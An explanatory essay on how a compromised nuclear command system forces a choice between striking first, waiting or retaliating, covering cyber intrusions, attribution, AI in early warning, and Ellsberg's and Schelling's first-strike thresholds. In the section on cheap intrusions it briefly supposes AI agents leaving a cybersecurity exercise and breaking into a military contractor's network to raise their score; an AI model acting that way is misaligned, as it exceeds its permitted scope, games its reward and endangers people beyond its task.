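# Nuclear escalation dilemmas in AI-enabled conflict: striking first, waiting or retaliating

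## What is a compromised nuclear command system, and what choice does it force?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links by which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides whether to use its own nuclear weapons, and sends the order to launch crews. Every nuclear-armed state needs such a system because its weapons cannot deter an attack if nobody can order their use. Replacing analogue equipment with digital equipment gives rivals more ways to break in. A government that discovers a break-in during a crisis can attack while its orders still get through, wait, or rely on being able to retaliate if the enemy attacks. Strategists have debated similar choices since the 1950s. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to process warnings, analyse intelligence and conduct cyber operations, all of which affect how a break-in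 happens and how leaders interpret it.

### A crisis with the orders in doubt

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an imaginary crisis in Europe. Attackers have spent months mapping weak points in the American command system. Diplomacy between NATO and Russia collapses. Russia disperses its mobile missiles and moves aircraft forward that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Nobody has launched anything, but NATO finds intruders in its command networks, and American satellites pick up heat that could come from missiles in preparation.

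Suppose the president now receives another report, in which an intelligence agency says it believes the intruders can block launch orders from reaching the forces. The agency does not know how many channels they can block, or whether the outage would last ten minutes or two days. The missiles, submarines and bombers are all intact, and the only doubt is whether launch orders would reach them.

Russia has not announced any of this, which is unsurprising. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a state cannot easily threaten a rival with a cyber intrusion, because a rival who learns of the intrusion can fix the vulnerability. The president has therefore learned something Russia wanted to keep secret, and does not know whether Russia is aware of the leak.

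### From sensor to launch crew

The path of a warning through the American system shows what such an intruder could break. Far more is public about this system than about any other, and Hays describes the steps. Infrared satellites would probably detect a missile launch first, from the rocket's heat, and ground radars would then track the missile. Under American practice, officers need two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before they treat a warning as fully credible. They then hold conferences, first to assess the data, then to bring in the president and choose a response, and finally to oversee the orders. All of this has to fit into 15 to 30 minutes for missiles fired from another continent, and into less for missiles from a nearby submarine.

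Only the president can order nuclear use. He proves his identity with codes on a card he keeps with him or nearby, and he chooses among prepared options in a briefcase carried by a military aide. The command centre in the Pentagon turns his choice into a short encrypted text, the Emergency Action Message, and transmits it over several channels at once. These include ordinary military radio, protected satellites, and very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long antennas. The very-low-frequency signals penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive them without surfacing. Launch crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, and two people must independently confirm it and act. Most weapons also carry an electronic lock, the permissive action link, which opens only with the right code. If the ground command centres fail, aircraft can take over. One type, the E-6B,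 can itself send launch commands to land-based missiles.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is made up of many separate systems. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, and that many conventional networks and sensors feed into them. An intruder who compromises one part may not have touched the rest, so a leader who is told "the system is compromised" should want to know which part.

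Other states build their systems differently. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites a report that Chinese nuclear orders would probably go straight from the top military leadership to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands. The reported chain of command is an outside reconstruction, since China publishes principles and few operational details. British prime ministers write letters telling the captains of their missile submarines what to do if all contact with home is lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar, so an American president whose communications were blocked would have less to fall back on.

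All these arrangements try to meet what specialists call the "always/never" requirement: the weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. Lindsay explains that these goals conflict because weapons that are ready to fire at a moment's notice, or that are triggered automatically, are more likely to go off by mistake, while weapons under many locks and safeguards are more likely to be lost, destroyed or disabled before anyone can use them. This conflict limits what the president in the European crisis can do about blocked orders. He could authorize lower commanders in advance to launch under stated conditions, which is called pre-delegation. That would make the weapons more likely to be launched when he wants them used, but also more likely to be launched when he doesn't, in a crisis where sensors are already giving ambiguous readings.

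### Four kinds of compromise

NC3 is compromised when an adversary or intruder can read, corrupt, delay or block part of the system. Different kinds of compromise can leave a leader in very different positions.

The mildest form of compromise is the theft of information. The intruder reads war plans, force locations or message traffic but changes nothing, so the leader's sensors still work and orders still go out. The loss of secrecy can matter a good deal if the intruder has learned where mobile missiles hide, because an enemy could use that knowledge for a counterforce attack (an attack on nuclear weapons and their command system, as opposed to cities). The state can move the forces, change the codes and rewrite the plans, which takes time but doesn't require firing at anyone.

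An intruder who plants false data in the warning system might fake an attack or hide a real one. The president can still send orders but can no longer trust the warnings those orders depend on. The two-sensor rule helps, because the intruder would have to deceive a satellite and a radar in matching ways. A leader can also call the other government, or wait to see whether anything lands. Waiting is tolerable if enough of the country's forces would survive a real attack, so a state with well-hidden submarines can wait out a doubtful warning more safely than a state with a few exposed missiles.

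If communications are blocked, which is the danger in the European case, the president may know exactly what is happening and still be unable to act on it. The severity depends on how long the outage lasts and which weapons the order has to reach. Land-based missiles in known silos could be destroyed within the half hour that an attack takes to arrive, so even a short outage could prevent their launch. A submarine at sea would probably survive and could carry out the same order the next day if a channel had reopened by then. While the channels still work, the president can send up the command aircraft, test the backup links, disperse forces, or pre-delegate launch authority.

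Forged or altered orders most directly threaten the "never" half of the requirement. An intruder who could write convincing messages might cause a launch that no leader wanted, or cancel one that a leader did want. The sealed codes, the two-person rule and the locks on the weapons exist largely to prevent this. A president who suspected forgery could tell crews to ignore all orders until they received new codes, but would have no usable deterrent until then. Attacking the suspected forger would not stop a false order already on its way.

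Lindsay thinks attacks on nuclear command systems are very hard. An attacker needs long reconnaissance, rare expertise, rehearsal, and knowledge of how the enemy's staff would cope when systems failed. He compares such attacks with Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iranian uranium enrichment, which took years to prepare and had an easier target. Lindsay wrote in 2019, and AI tools now do some of the work he counts as a barrier. But they do not obviously provide secret knowledge of a rival's routines or a chance to test the attack beforehand. The rival in the European case may therefore be wrong about what it can do, and an intelligence agency that has read the rival's files would make the same mistake.

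### What the discovery puts at risk

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make the act not worth doing. It depends on the threat's credibility, meaning how likely the target thinks it is that the other side will carry it out. A first strike is a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not yet used nuclear weapons, and strategists usually mean one aimed at the enemy's nuclear forces. A second strike is the retaliation that follows. A state has second-strike capability if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Blocked launch orders threaten that capability even if no warheads are damaged.

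Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. When both sides are sure they could retaliate, neither gains much by striking first, and both can wait. Shanahan argues that a state which loses confidence in its ability to retaliate has more reason to pre-empt. His example is AI that can find submarines, but the argument also applies to blocked orders. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, a short piece by a graduate student, warns that leaders who distrust their NC3 "might lash out", but gives no case in which any leader did. Lindsay says the opposite is also possible. A government that discovers its command system is failing has learned that it would probably do badly in a war, and it could reasonably decide to end the crisis on poor terms instead of fighting.

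Going first can also be either pre-emptive or preventive. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy attack is imminent, and preventively to head off a later, uncertain threat. In the European crisis, the dispersed missiles and the heat signatures are weak evidence that an attack may be near. The report about blocked orders is instead evidence that the state may become helpless at a time of the rival's choosing. If the president struck because of that report alone, the attack would be preventive, even if he called it pre-emptive. The two reasons are easy to confuse under pressure, because the fear of an attack and the fear of losing the means to answer one both make it seem that the state must act now or lose its chance.

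### The decision as a tree

The president's position can now be set out in order.

- **The finding:** a rival may be able to block launch orders. Nobody knows whether the access works, how long an outage would last, or whether the rival intends to attack.
  - **The state strikes now.**
    - If the rival was about to attack, the strike may reduce the damage. The rival answers with whatever survives.
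    - If the rival was not about to attack, the state has started a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened.
  - **The state waits.**
    - If the rival does not attack, there is no nuclear war. The state may have paid for this with concessions, or with a period of weakness.
    - If the rival attacks and the orders get through, the leader decides whether to retaliate.
    - If the rival attacks and the orders do not get through, there is no retaliation, at least until a channel reopens.

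The first decision is between striking and waiting. Retaliation becomes an option only if the leader waits and the attack comes. A leader who says "we will rely on retaliation" has therefore chosen to wait, and is also predicting what he or his successor will do later, through a command system that may not be working. How probable an attack has to be before striking looks better than waiting depends on how much damage the strike would prevent and how much the rival could still do afterwards.

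Waiting, or passive acceptance, means any response to the compromise that does not use force, though "passive" is slightly inaccurate for some of these responses. The state can quietly repair the vulnerability. It can switch to backup channels and raise the alert level, which protects its forces but may look to the rival like preparation for an attack. It can tell the rival that it has found the intrusion, hoping the rival will doubt whether the access still works. It can also negotiate or make concessions on the issue behind the crisis.

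A state can launch on warning, after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. It can also launch under attack, after the first detonations, or ride the attack out and respond when it is over. Hays writes that American plans contain elements of all three and that the government deliberately does not say which it would prefer. Launch on warning is hard to place in the decision tree because, if the warning is false, a leader who believes he is ordering a second strike is actually ordering a first. It would also help little in the European case, because even a short outage would block an order that has to arrive within minutes.

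### Where AI already enters

Nuclear warning has been partly automated since at least the 1970s, when American satellites could automatically recognise the infrared signature of a missile plume. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi also discusses AI that detects unusual patterns in sensor readings, so that operators can recognise a faulty instrument. Such a tool might also help against false data, though a careful intruder would try to make the readings look normal.

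The ambitions for data analysis are larger. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for software that merges radar, satellite images, video and classified reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, sets a limit of five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, and a goal of two. It asks for displays that people can read and for direct machine-to-machine output to drive automated command-and-control workflows. The request does not mention nuclear launch decisions, but nuclear warning depends on detecting missile threats.

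Planning is further behind. Hays describes tools that would simulate an adversary's reactions during a crisis, but only as a possible use of AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, behind conventional planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They name one nuclear area where work has continued, the cybersecurity of NC3. This is the use closest to the European case. Hays says AI could detect interference in communications and reroute messages faster than any human operator, but he lists such rerouting as a medium risk because it could accidentally bypass part of the decision chain.

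Sources differ on how far AI has entered NC3 and the systems around it. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or formal decision procedures, though he thought it was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise to support intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to decision-makers. Part of the difference reflects a year of change, and part reflects how NC3 is defined. Software that defends an NC3 network, for example, can be counted as part of NC3 or as a neighbouring system. Neither source reports that any state has handed a launch decision to AI.

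Official positions reserve that decision for humans. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the agreement is not binding. A 2022 statement by the United States, Britain and France makes a similar commitment but does not mention AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Saalman notes that China's arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to an older and vaguer formula, human control over "relevant weapon systems", and that Indian officials almost entirely avoid discussing nuclear AI.

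Cotton's wording is broader than the Biden–Xi agreement because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order he gives. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that having a human in the loop is enough when that human depends on AI-produced assessments. In the European crisis, an AI program might have detected the intrusion, assessed which channels were at risk and estimated how long the outage would last, and the president himself would still have decided whether to strike or wait.

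## Can a government tell what an intrusion means?

The president in the European crisis knows that intruders are in the command network and may be able to block launch orders, but he does not know why they are there. They may be spying, preparing an attack, or targeting conventional forces that use the same network. They may not be Russian, and some of what looks like their work may be a malfunction. A first strike would be pre-emptive only if an attack were imminent, so the decision depends heavily on whether he can rule out the other explanations in time.

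### Spying or preparing to attack

Most cyberattacks need groundwork inside the target network, because the attacker has to learn its layout and secure a way back in. The network's operators often cannot tell this groundwork from espionage, according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article on crises between China and the United States.

A government may not be able to tell what an intrusion means by examining the code, even though a program that can only copy files is a spying tool and one that can erase data or shut down a transmitter is a weapon. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, gives two reasons. Analysts may need longer to work out what the code does than leaders have to decide. And even if they prove that it can only copy files, the intruder could bring in something destructive through the same vulnerability until the defenders find and close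 it.

The files that the intruder copied are another clue. Nuclear rivals have a defensive reason to watch each other's forces, to see whether the other side is getting ready to launch. An intruder who reads alert levels may want only this warning, while one who collects the positions of mobile missiles may be preparing a counterforce attack. But a single message log could easily contain both. Discovering an intrusion is alarming whatever the intruder wanted. As Acton points out, a state rarely learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but finding an intruder in its command network proves that a defence has failed.

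If the analysts establish that the code is a weapon, they will know that someone wanted the option of an attack, but not whether anyone has decided to use the code. States put such code into rivals' networks in peacetime and leave it dormant in case they need it, so it may be years old. Better evidence of a decision to attack would come from outside the network. The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that blocking a rival's command links would achieve little by itself, because the rival would restore them and would by then be expecting an attack. Blocking them makes sense just before a strike on the rival's weapons. So if Russia were about to use its access, its missile forces should be preparing too. In the European crisis they seem to be, but Russia would also disperse its missiles if it feared an American attack.

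### A conventional target on a shared network

Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, links or bases, an overlap called entanglement. A Carnegie Endowment volume by Russian and Chinese experts uses the word more broadly, to include threats from non-nuclear weapons to nuclear ones. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton examined how entanglement could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one that neither side wanted.

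If an American satellite carries both orders to tank units and nuclear launch orders, Russia would have good reason to disable it in a conventional war to slow down the tanks. This would also cut the nuclear link, and American commanders would have to guess whether Russia had meant to disrupt the tanks or the nuclear deterrent. Russian or Chinese commanders would face the same problem if the United States attacked their systems.

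Acton describes three ways in which a wrong guess could lead to escalation:

- **Crisis instability:** a state fears that the enemy is about to disarm it, and uses its weapons while it can.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** a state takes the damage for the opening move of a nuclear attack. The United States might, for example, read interference with its early-warning system as an attempt to weaken its missile defences, which rely on the same data, before a nuclear launch.
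- **The damage-limitation window:** a state plans to destroy part of the enemy's arsenal if nuclear war comes, sees that it is losing the sensors it would need for this, and has reason to act before they are gone.

Misinterpreted warning matters most for the president, because it can occur even if he is sure that his submarines would survive. American policy has also made the mistake more dangerous. When Acton wrote in 2020, the United States explicitly kept open, in its official nuclear posture, the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

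Malware can also reach a nuclear system by accident. An attacker who targets a conventional network must rely on intelligence about what else is connected to it, and cannot test the malware on the real target without risking its discovery. Physically separating the networks helps, but the separation is rarely complete. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these link the two command systems.

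The president's staff could look for signs that the intruders targeted something only the nuclear forces use, such as the equipment that authenticates launch orders. Such signs would make a purely conventional purpose hard to believe, unless the malware had spread there by accident. But if the intruders are in a satellite link that conventional and nuclear forces share, there may be no such signs.

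### A third party or a malfunction

In February 1998, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials "assumed" that Iraq was responsible, according to the White House official Richard Clarke. The intruders turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Acton uses this case to show how a crisis can distort attribution, or identifying who is behind an intrusion. Investigators usually become more accurate and more confident the longer they work, but a leader may have to act before they finish, and the obvious suspect is the country he is already confronting. Gartzke and Lindsay are less worried because they expect attribution to be fairly easy in a nuclear crisis, when there are so few plausible suspects, though they concede that a mistake could have severe consequences.

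The 1998 case counts against them, since the approaching war made Iraq look guilty. Their argument is stronger for launch-order systems, which teenagers are unlikely to get into. But China and North Korea also have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, and code that China planted two years ago could be discovered during a confrontation with Russia and mistaken for Russian code. Acton leaves open how dangerous such a mistake would be. A leader who knew that the attribution was uncertain might respond mildly, or might see the intrusion as the prelude to an all-out attack and feel unable to wait.

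Some disruptions may be accidental. Loose circuits and faulty computer parts have caused false missile warnings, and they could also interrupt communications. Engineers could identify a malfunction by reproducing it or by finding the same worn component elsewhere. In a crisis they may not have time, and a skilled attacker would try to make an attack look like a malfunction. They may also be biased, because, as Acton notes, staff who would otherwise be blamed for a malfunction have a motive to call it an attack.

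Unlike a false missile warning, which is disproved when nothing lands, the suspicion that someone has tampered with launch orders can last indefinitely, because the surest test would be to send a real order. Acton argues that a state might reasonably suspect an attack without any sign of one if it thinks its rival could attack undetected.

### Why the owner of an exploit keeps quiet

If Russia does have the access, it could try to use it as leverage by telling the president that his orders will not get through and that he should give way. Gartzke and Lindsay explain why Russia would probably say nothing, in an argument they call the cyber commitment problem.

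A state loses little by displaying its nuclear weapons. No defence can reliably stop every missile, so a rival who has counted them still can't do much about them. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square, and both superpowers could judge roughly how bad a war would be. But a state that reveals a cyber exploit loses it. If the state describes the exploit in enough detail to make a threat believable, the target learns where to look and cannot credibly promise to leave the vulnerability unrepaired. A vaguer threat sounds like a bluff. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched their systems within weeks of its discovery.

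So the owner hides the exploit, and the two governments enter the crisis with different estimates of their strength. Both think they can stand firm, Moscow because American retaliation may fail and Washington because it expects its retaliation to succeed. Each expects the other to back down, and each takes risks it would avoid if both had the same information. This follows a general theory of war, in which states fight because they disagree about how a war would go and cannot safely share the facts that would settle the disagreement. Gartzke and Lindsay compare the hidden exploit to Japan's plan to attack Pearl Harbor, which Japan could not use as a threat because the United States would have dispersed the fleet.

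On this argument, the most dangerous compromise is one that the victim has not noticed. The president's discovery has removed that danger, since he now knows that he may be weaker than he thought and can make concessions. It has also created new ones:

- If the compromise is real and he cannot repair it yet, Moscow can try to coerce him while it lasts, or he may strike for fear of losing the means to.
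- If the report is false, Moscow could win the same concessions by bluffing.
- If he does repair the system, both sides can again agree on the balance of strength. But he has learned that Moscow was preparing to disable his deterrent, and the hostility may grow from there.

The argument assumes that the owner trusts the exploit, but Acton stresses that such weapons are hard to test and that nuclear states probably all have several command systems, which would not all fail together. He thinks an attack would at best work as a "pause button" that delays retaliation. A cautious Russian leader would not risk the country's survival on such an exploit, but leaders may not be that cautious. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) cites wargame research suggesting that exploits make their owners overconfident, which is especially dangerous if the exploit threatens the other side's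 second-strike capability.

### How the structure of the network matters

Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks that researchers have debated cyber operations and nuclear war without paying enough attention to how command networks are built. She distinguishes three routes to nuclear use. In deliberate escalation, a state uses nuclear weapons as part of its strategy. In inadvertent escalation, a conventional war leads to nuclear use that was not originally planned, usually because one side misreads the other's attacks. In accidental use, a misunderstood order or a failed safety mechanism sets off weapons that nobody chose to use.

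Her argument borrows from network theory. A node is a point that handles information, such as a radar or a command post, and pathways connect the nodes. A network with many small nodes and many pathways, like the internet, keeps working after losing many of them, while a centralised network, which depends on a few large nodes, can collapse after losing one or two. States still choose centralised networks for nuclear command because these are efficient and give leaders tight control over who can order a launch. Her table combines the type of network with entanglement.

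| | A few large nodes, limited pathways | Many small nodes, multiple pathways |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

The reasoning behind the table depends on how certain each side is. An attacker that faces a few large, purely nuclear nodes knows what it is hitting and can expect widespread damage, so a first strike looks more attractive. More nodes and pathways make the attacker less sure of success, which discourages a planned strike. They also make the defenders less sure of what is vulnerable and more likely to be surprised by a failure.

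American missile warning now falls into two cells of the table. For most of the nuclear age it relied on a few satellites that rarely served conventional forces as well, which puts that older system in the bottom left. Today the sensors are numerous and shared with conventional forces, which puts them in the top right, and an attack on one of them would make little difference. But they send their data to a few large processing centres, also shared, which belong in the top left. (The data-merging software that the Defense Innovation Unit has requested could become another such centre.) The centres do not fit their cell neatly, since Schneider thinks that attacks on them could encourage deliberate as well as inadvertent escalation, by blinding a country before a first strike. The table seems more useful for judging which part of a network an intruder has reached than for ranking whole countries.

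Schneider is most concerned about intruders who leave a processing centre running and alter its data. Even a small manipulation could lead operators who do not fully understand the algorithms to distrust everything the system shows them. A government that no longer trusts its warnings may put its forces on alert and pre-delegate launch authority, and a minor fault could then lead to accidental nuclear use. She also calls attacks on command nodes and on the weapons' own components "most dangerous". The rankings are compatible if those attacks would do the most harm but are very hard to carry out, while attacks on trust in data are much more likely.

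Her table lists hypotheses, and she acknowledges evidence against them. Studies of past cyber operations, surveys and wargames have generally found that cyber operations do not make crises more violent. But few of those past operations came close to nuclear command, so we can only guess whether leaders would stay as calm about an intrusion there.

### CANOPY WING

During the Cold War, the Soviet bloc learned of CANOPY WING, an American programme directed against its command system, when an East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents on it, allegedly from a source in NATO. Gartzke and Lindsay list some of the measures in the documents: electronically blocking communications immediately before an attack to make a counterattack impossible, destroying command bunkers with precision weapons, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines.

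The accounts agree on this outline but not on what the programme was. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, called it a war plan in the title of a 2014 article. Lindsay quotes Warsaw Pact officials from that article, who said that the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Gartzke and Lindsay call it a special access programme, meaning one with unusually tight secrecy, and warn that the details are sketchy. They infer from the list that the programme was meant to help NATO strike first and limit the damage from any retaliation. The public story comes from the East German side, so there is better support for the documents' existence than for this inference.

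If the documents were genuine, they showed Moscow that the United States was working on ways to disable Soviet command, which a discovered intrusion usually leaves uncertain. They did not show whether Washington intended to start a war or wanted the means in case one came. Soviet intelligence was already struggling with that question. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes Project RYaN, a programme that the KGB began in 1981 and later ran with East Germany to detect preparations for a Western first strike. Its catalogue grew to 292 warning signs, which analysts apparently never ranked or weighted. The KGB and its East German counterpart had good agents inside NATO headquarters, who reported that NATO's crisis procedures were designed to warn of a Soviet attack. The two services concluded that the same procedures could also be used to prepare a Western attack.

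The Soviet Union did not strike. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, privately told East Germany's security minister that he thought the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. A leader can evidently believe a rival is preparing to disarm him and still wait. But Moscow learned of CANOPY WING from stolen papers in peacetime, a much easier position than finding intruders in its network during a confrontation.

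### Cheap intrusions, and intrusions nobody ordered

Gartzke and Lindsay wrote in 2016 that perhaps only a few states could carry out offensive cyber operations. AI tools that do part of the skilled work could widen that group, and a crisis would then narrow the list of suspects less than Gartzke and Lindsay expected.

Such tools would not by themselves let many states block a launch order, since an attacker would still need secret knowledge of how the rival's command staff work. The ordinary military and contractor networks around NC3 are probably more exposed. More intruders might get into them, and malware could spread from there. If exploits became easy to find, that might even ease the cyber commitment problem, since a state with ten ways into a rival's system could reveal one as a threat and keep the other nine secret. Nothing public suggests that any state has that many ways into a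 rival's nuclear command system.

An intrusion could also happen without anyone ordering it. For example, a Russian company might give AI agents a cybersecurity exercise, and the agents might go outside the exercise and break into an American military contractor's network, looking for anything that would raise their score.

Investigators normally want to know who is behind an intrusion because the answer helps to explain its purpose. But they could correctly trace these agents to a Russian data centre and still be wrong to think that Moscow had sent them. If Moscow had not sent them, its denial would be true, but Washington would have little reason to believe it. AI may help investigators work out faster what malware does, which would shorten one of the delays that Acton describes, but they still could not tell from the code what a foreign leader had decided.

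In 2020, Acton proposed that states assure one another that only a head of state or government could approve a cyber operation against another state's nuclear command system, including the parts it shares with conventional forces. This would probably reduce such operations. But it would also make any intrusion that did occur look as if a leader had approved it, even if AI agents had acted without that approval.

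## When would striking first make sense?

A president who cannot find out in time what the intruders want has to act on an estimate of how likely an attack is. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) worked out how high that estimate must be before striking first becomes the better choice. His calculation is a good way to test the "use it or lose it" argument, which comes up whenever a nuclear force looks vulnerable. The argument is that a state should fire its weapons today because they may not work tomorrow.

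### How sure would a leader have to be?

Suppose a government can either strike, meaning launch an all-out nuclear attack, or wait, which stands for the best alternative to striking. Its enemy has the same options, so there are four possible outcomes. The government gives each one a number for how good or bad it would be:

- **V11:** neither side strikes.
- **V21:** we strike and the enemy does not.
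- **V12:** the enemy strikes and we do not strike first.
- **V22:** both sides strike.

Let peace be 0 and the worst outcome −100. The leader's ratings of outcomes in between reflect which gambles he would accept. If he rates a successful first strike at −60, he thinks it exactly as bad as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the worst outcome and a 40 percent chance of peace.

Now let q be his estimate of the chance that the enemy is going to strike. The expected value of each option is:

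Wait: (1 − q) × V11 + q × V12

Strike: (1 − q) × V21 + q × V22

Striking is better when the value of striking exceeds the value of waiting, which rearranges to:

q × (V22 − V12) > (1 − q) × (V11 − V21)

The left side is the harm that striking avoids if the enemy really is about to attack, multiplied by the chance that he is. The right side is the harm of starting a war that the enemy was not going to start, multiplied by the chance that he wasn't. Solving for q gives the threshold:

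q > (V11 − V21) / [(V11 − V21) + (V22 − V12)]

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If a leader prefers peace to a one-sided strike and gains nothing by striking when the enemy also strikes, he should wait, no matter how sure he is that an attack is coming. But if he prefers a one-sided strike to peace, he may want to strike even an enemy who has no intention of attacking. Ellsberg warned against assuming that nuclear weapons on both sides rule this out, because if the enemy's retaliatory force is badly exposed, the attacker might be able to bear the damage from retaliation.

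Schelling (1980) gives the four-outcome version as a rule about odds in a footnote in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Ellsberg's formula leaves out V22 because he assumed that striking gives the same result whether or not the enemy was preparing to attack. His threshold is therefore (V11 − V21) / (V11 − V12), which is lower. Which formula is better depends on timing. If the enemy's attack is still a day away, a strike catches its missiles on the ground and Ellsberg's formula is about right. If both sides' missiles leave within minutes of each other, V22 is much closer to V12. A leader who acts early therefore needs less certainty that an attack is coming, but will usually also have less evidence of one.

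### What the compromise does to the threshold

These numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter. With a sound command system, an American first strike might be worth −60, because the surviving Russian weapons would still destroy many American cities. Being struck first is worse, at −85, and an exchange of strikes is nearly as bad, at −80.

| State of the command system | V11 | V21 | V12 | V22 | Threshold | Ellsberg's threshold |
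|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | −60 | −85 | −80 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Later retaliation blocked, launch now unaffected | 0 | −60 | −100 | −80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Later retaliation blocked, launch now hampered | 0 | −80 | −100 | −95 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Even chance that a launch now is hampered | 0 | −70 | −100 | −87.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

With a sound system, the threshold is 60 / (60 + 5), or 0.92, so the president should strike only if he thinks the odds of an attack are better than 12 to 1. If the compromise will block later retaliation but not a launch now, V12 falls to −100 and the threshold to 60 / (60 + 20), or 0.75. The "use it or lose it" argument has some force in this case, since odds of 3 to 1 are enough.

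If the intruders can also hamper a launch now, some missiles never get their orders, so the American strike destroys less and Russia retaliates with more. The threshold rises to 80 / (80 + 5), or 0.94, slightly higher than with a sound system. The "use it or lose it" argument therefore holds only if the compromise would block a later strike but not one launched today. That is possible if the intruders' code is still dormant, but the president in the European crisis does not know whether it is. If he thinks there is an even chance that an order given today is safe, the threshold is 0.85.

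The fall of V12 from −85 to −100 also needs a justification. The Russian attack would destroy the same American cities whether or not the United States could retaliate. Losing that ability makes the outcome worse only if retaliation would have been worth something, perhaps to stop further attacks, to bargain for an end to the war, or to punish Russia. A president who thought retaliation pointless would leave V12 at −85 and the threshold at 0.92. He would still have reason to worry about blocked orders, because they make a Russian attack more tempting and so raise q.

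### Fear of the other side's fear

Moscow is more likely to strike if it thinks Washington is likely to strike. The economist Schelling compared the problem to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether such fears could drive two rational sides into a war that neither wanted.

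In one such round, again with invented numbers, the exploit would let Moscow strike first and face much weaker retaliation, so its V21 is only −30. Its V12 is −85 and its V22 is −70, which gives it a threshold of 30 / (30 + 15), or 0.67. At first Moscow puts the chance of an American strike at 0.4, below its threshold, so it waits. Washington puts the chance of a Russian strike at 0.3 and also waits.

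Then Washington finds the intrusion, disperses its bombers and sends up its command aircraft. Moscow can't tell whether the Americans are protecting their forces or preparing to use them. It also realises that a president who fears losing his ability to retaliate needs less certainty to strike first. It raises its estimate of the chance of an American attack to 0.7, which is above its threshold for striking first. American planners follow this reasoning and raise their own estimate of the chance of a Russian attack from 0.3 to 0.9, above their threshold of 0.75. Both governments would now rather strike than wait, although both would still prefer peace.

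Ellsberg noticed a similar effect in a proposal to base slow, unprotected missiles in Europe. The missiles would hardly survive a Soviet attack, so they would do little to deter one, but they would make an American first strike more damaging. The Soviet Union would then need less evidence of an American attack to prefer striking first, and it would have more reason to expect one. A Russian exploit against American command has the same drawback for Russia if the Americans discover it, because the discovery gives them a new reason to strike.

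Schelling's own answer was more reassuring than the burglar story suggests. In his basic game, peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking by surprise 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, restraint is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose. If it is 0.8 on both sides, restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Below the threshold of 0.5, each side can see that the other has no reason to pre-empt, so "he thinks that I think" reasoning gives neither a motive to attack. In the example above, the pressure to attack came from outside that reasoning, when Moscow could not interpret the dispersal.

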